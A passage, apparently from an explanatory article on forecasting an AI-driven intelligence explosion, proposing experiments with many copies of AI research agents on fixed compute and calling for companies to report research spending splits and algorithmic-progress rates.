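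AI agents would make convenient participants because a company can start the same agent many times with no memory of earlier trials, which it can't do with people. It could also run one agent, then 100, then 10,000, giving each group the same few chips for experiments. If progress levelled off as the number of agents grew, the company would have measured the ceiling directly, over a much wider range than any study of factories has covered. The result might still not apply to large models. To find out, researchers would have to test the agents' discoveries on models of increasing size, and only a few companies can afford to test the largest.

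Other gaps need better records more than new experiments. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers, because estimates of *r* depend on that split. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, more than knowing all the other inputs together. AI companies are best placed to measure that rate, but Anthropic removed its estimates of algorithmic progress, among other material, from METR's assessment.
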